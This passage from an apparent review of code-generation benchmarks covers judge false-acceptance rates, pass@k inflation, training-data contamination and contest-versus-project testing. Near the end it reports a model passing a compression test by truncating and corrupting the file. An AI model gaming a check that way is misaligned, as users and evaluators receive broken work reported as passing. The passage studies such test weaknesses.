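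Correcting every model's acceptance rate with the same false acceptance rate can make the scores less accurate. Suppose a weak model gets 30% of its programs right and a strong one gets 90% right. The judge accepts 98% of the correct programs from each, along with 2% of the weak model's incorrect programs and 30% of the strong model's. The acceptance rates are then 30.8% and 91.2%, and the gap of 60.4 points is close to the true gap of 60. Correcting both rates with a false acceptance rate of 10% changes the scores to 23.6% and 92.3%, a gap of nearly 69 points.

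Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that weaker models' accepted programs were more often wrong, which looks like the opposite pattern. Both results can hold because a weak model writes many more wrong programs. If Vicuna-7B got 10% of its programs right and GPT-4o got 87% right, then at Iyengar's rates about 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 4% of GPT-4o's.

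### Several tries at each problem

Repeated sampling gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model writes ten wrong programs for a problem, and each has a 4% chance of acceptance. If the chances are independent, at least one passes with probability

1 − 0.96^10 = 33.5%

Pass@10 would then count the problem as solved. (This 4% is a share of wrong programs, whereas the 4.1% measured on UOJ was a share of accepted ones.)

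The chances are rarely independent, because all ten programs face the same tests and often contain the same mistake. Errors therefore cluster on the problems with weak tests. The next table keeps the average at 4% but distributes the errors differently:

| Chance that a wrong program passes | Problems where at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|
| 4% on every problem | 33.5% |
| 8% on half the problems, 0% on the rest | 28.3% |
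| 40% on a tenth of the problems, 0% on the rest | 9.9% |
| 100% on 4% of the problems, 0% on the rest | 4.0% |

For a given average, ten tries can produce at most 33.5%, and clustering lowers that figure. But problems with weak tests become almost certain to count as solved. In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, a subset of tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the effect.

Correct programs also cluster on certain problems. Iyengar cites Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that solved 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them.

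The problems that a model keeps failing are where extra tries do the most damage. Take a hard problem on which 1% of a model's programs are correct and the judge accepts 4% of the wrong ones, with s still at 0.98. After 100 tries:

- the judge has accepted at least one program with a probability of 99.4%
- the model has written at least one correct program with a probability of 63%
- the first program that the judge accepted is correct with a probability of only 20%.

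Stroebl and colleagues saw this on HumanEval. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so later tries went mostly to hard tasks, and the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose. If the harm from a wrong program is four times the benefit of a correct one, the four models they examined did best with five tries or fewer, even when extra tries cost nothing.

Clustering also affects the correction formula. The formula still holds for single programs, but f must be averaged over the wrong programs that the tested model writes. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy problems whose tests accept 2% of wrong programs and 50 hard ones whose tests accept 20%. A model that solves half the easy problems and a tenth of the hard ones has an average f of 13.6%. A model that fails only on hard problems has an f of 20%, even if the two models make the same kinds of mistakes.

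It also makes f harder to estimate. Ten programs for each of 100 problems are not 1,000 independent observations, since a few badly tested problems can supply most of the errors. A researcher also can't put a pass@10 score into the formula with error rates for single programs, and has to estimate the error rates separately for each problem. Iyengar instead pooled the error rates of language models checking answers to science questions, and predicted a benefit of 10.0 points from extra checks, about twice the actual 4.8.

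### Solutions that the model has already seen

Better tests reduce false acceptances, but they cannot detect contamination. If a model reproduces a published solution, the program is correct and the judge should accept it. But the resulting score overstates how well the model would do on new problems. A model that reproduces solutions to 40% of a benchmark and solves 30% of the rest will score 58%, although it would solve only 30% of new problems.

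Researchers usually look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. Jain and colleagues did this in 2024 with LiveCodeBench. A DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month the company released it. GPT-4o's score dropped on LeetCode problems from November 2023, its stated cutoff, onwards. The score of Mistral's Codestral fell from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady, and GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no sharp drop on either platform.

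The newer problems may simply be harder, which can lower a model's score a good deal. Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LeetCodeDataset*, tested models on 256 LeetCode problems from after July 2024. GPT-4o solved 81% of the easy ones, 33% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones. At those rates, it would score 42% on a set with equal numbers of each, but 34% if half the problems were hard and a quarter easy. A change in difficulty could therefore produce a drop about as large as Codestral's without any contamination.

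Comparing several models on the same problems can help distinguish changes in difficulty from contamination. Harder problems should lower every model's score at the same time, while contamination should make each model's score drop after its own training cutoff. Xia and colleagues found that three models' monthly scores rose and fell together, so they attributed the changes mainly to difficulty. In LiveCodeBench, the drops came at different times for different models, and some models had none.

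Another way is to compare problems of similar difficulty from before and after the model's training cutoff. Codeforces rates each problem by how well human contestants did on it. Huang and colleagues found that Codeforces accepted GPT-4's programs for 81% of the easiest problems from before the model's September 2021 cutoff, but for only 12% of later problems in the same range of ratings. For problems in the middle range, the rate fell from 44% to zero. Problems with the same rating may have become somewhat harder as contestants improved, but not by enough to explain such a sudden fall.

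Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, also allowed for difficulty. They counted how often each of about 8,100 Codeforces problems appeared in public code on GitHub. Among problems released before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often, with its odds of passing a test rising by 4.5% for each unit increase in the logarithm of the count. Among problems released after the cutoff, the effect was zero, with an upper limit of 1.4%. If the widely copied problems had just been easier in some way that the ratings missed, the advantage should have continued after the cutoff. They could not rule out every hidden cause, but together with Huang and colleagues' results, this is strong evidence that contamination raised GPT-4's scores.

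Newer studies show less sign of a sudden drop. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of long programming contests, found no notable change in any model's performance around its cutoff. On InteractBench, Li and colleagues found only gradual changes for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models as they excluded more of the older problems. However, a gradual curve is weak evidence that a model has seen none of the problems, because their method averages over all the remaining years and a model trained on problems from every year would also show no sudden drop.

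*DSEffi-Bench* (2026) split 1,000 data-science tasks at June 2024 and found that pass rates were on average 3.5% lower on the later ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%. Only 96 tasks were in the later group, so each model's score on them has a margin of error of about ten points. The paper also used the same dividing date for all 16 models, and the most recent ones may have trained on later tasks too.

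Live contests give better evidence about the strongest models. OpenAI's system could not have recited solutions to the five problems of the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, because nobody had published any. Its result shows that recitation is not needed for very high scores, but not how much recitation adds to OpenAI's scores on old LeetCode problems. Researchers still use old problems. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) tested two models on problems from before their cutoffs, and acknowledges that the scores combine retrieval with reasoning.

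The usual remedy is to use recent problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collected problems while contests were still running and left out LeetCode as especially prone to contamination. Xia and colleagues recommend problems from the past 6 to 12 months. LeetCode adds about 350 problems a year, so a six-month set has about 175, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The set also becomes contaminated once a newer model trains on it. Testing each model only on problems published after its release gives the models different problems, and *CurveShift* (2026) cautions that changes in the mix of problems then affect the comparison.

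Other methods depend less on dates. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) uses 83 problems from contests and university exams that the major judges do not host, so contamination is less likely but still possible. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) changes what a task asks for. For example, if the sum problem were changed to ask for the smallest sum, a model that had memorized the original might still write code that returns the largest. On one benchmark, such changes reduced the accuracy of a family of Qwen models by 46% on average, compared with 5% when only the wording changed. Some of the altered tasks may have been harder than the originals, so memorization may not explain the whole difference.

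### From contest problems to software projects

A model with a high contest rating can still do much worse on some types of contest problem. In LiveCodeBench Pro, OpenAI's o4-mini-high had an overall rating of 2116 but only about 1500 on interactive problems. Work on a software project differs from contest problems much more than contest problems differ from each other. A LeetCode problem states exactly what the program must do and usually needs one short function. Someone changing an existing project has to find out how the surrounding code works, and often what the change is supposed to achieve.

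Several of the researchers who found that LeetCode accepted 87.6% of GPT-4o's C programs later tested the model on real projects. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and two smaller models to make 212 changes that programmers had already made to eight open-source C projects. Each model got the relevant file and a human programmer's description of the change, and had one try at each change. The changes were small, with a median of four lines for a bug fix.

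Success rates ranged from 0% to 60% depending on the project, and many of the successes reproduced changes from the models' training data. The gap is smaller if we count only the changes that the researchers could run against a project's tests. There were 98 to 143 of these per model, and between 71.8% and 86.7% passed, not far below GPT-4o's rate on LeetCode. The comparison also involves different tasks, and none of the three models was among the strongest of 2026.

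Two of the changes show what LeetCode problems leave out. In one, the models had to write a function returning the size of a table. All three called a function or used a field that did not exist in the project, so the code did not compile. The description also said that the function should return 0 for invalid input, but the human programmer's version returned −1. An online judge's problem statement would have specified which value was correct. In the other change, the description nearly gave the answer by saying that the correct element was at index p. GPT-4o changed how the program calculated p, and the function still returned the wrong element.

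Newer models do much better on such work, but their scores depend heavily on the tasks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both test a model on changes to real software projects. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% and 69.2%. LeetCode would probably not show differences of this size, since nearly all the models Rua and colleagues tested scored above 90% there.

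The tests for software projects also miss more faults. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 solutions by recent models that had passed the tests of five benchmarks for such projects. An AI agent compared each solution with the task description and wrote new tests for requirements the solution might have missed. A new test counted only if the benchmark's own solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task required the behaviour it checked. These tests found faults in 34.4% of the solutions, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one task, the benchmark's test checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by cutting off the end of the file, which corrupted it.

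The 34.4% is far above the 4.1% of accepted programs that a model broke on UOJ, although the two searches used different methods. Part of the difference may come from disagreement about what the tasks required. A less resource-intensive version of Yao and colleagues' method agreed with the full version on only about half of the solutions it rejected, mainly because the task descriptions were unclear. Contest problems define the valid inputs and the right outputs, which prevents most such disputes. This precision makes their verdicts more reliable, but it also makes a contest score weak evidence of how well a model works out what a vague request requires.
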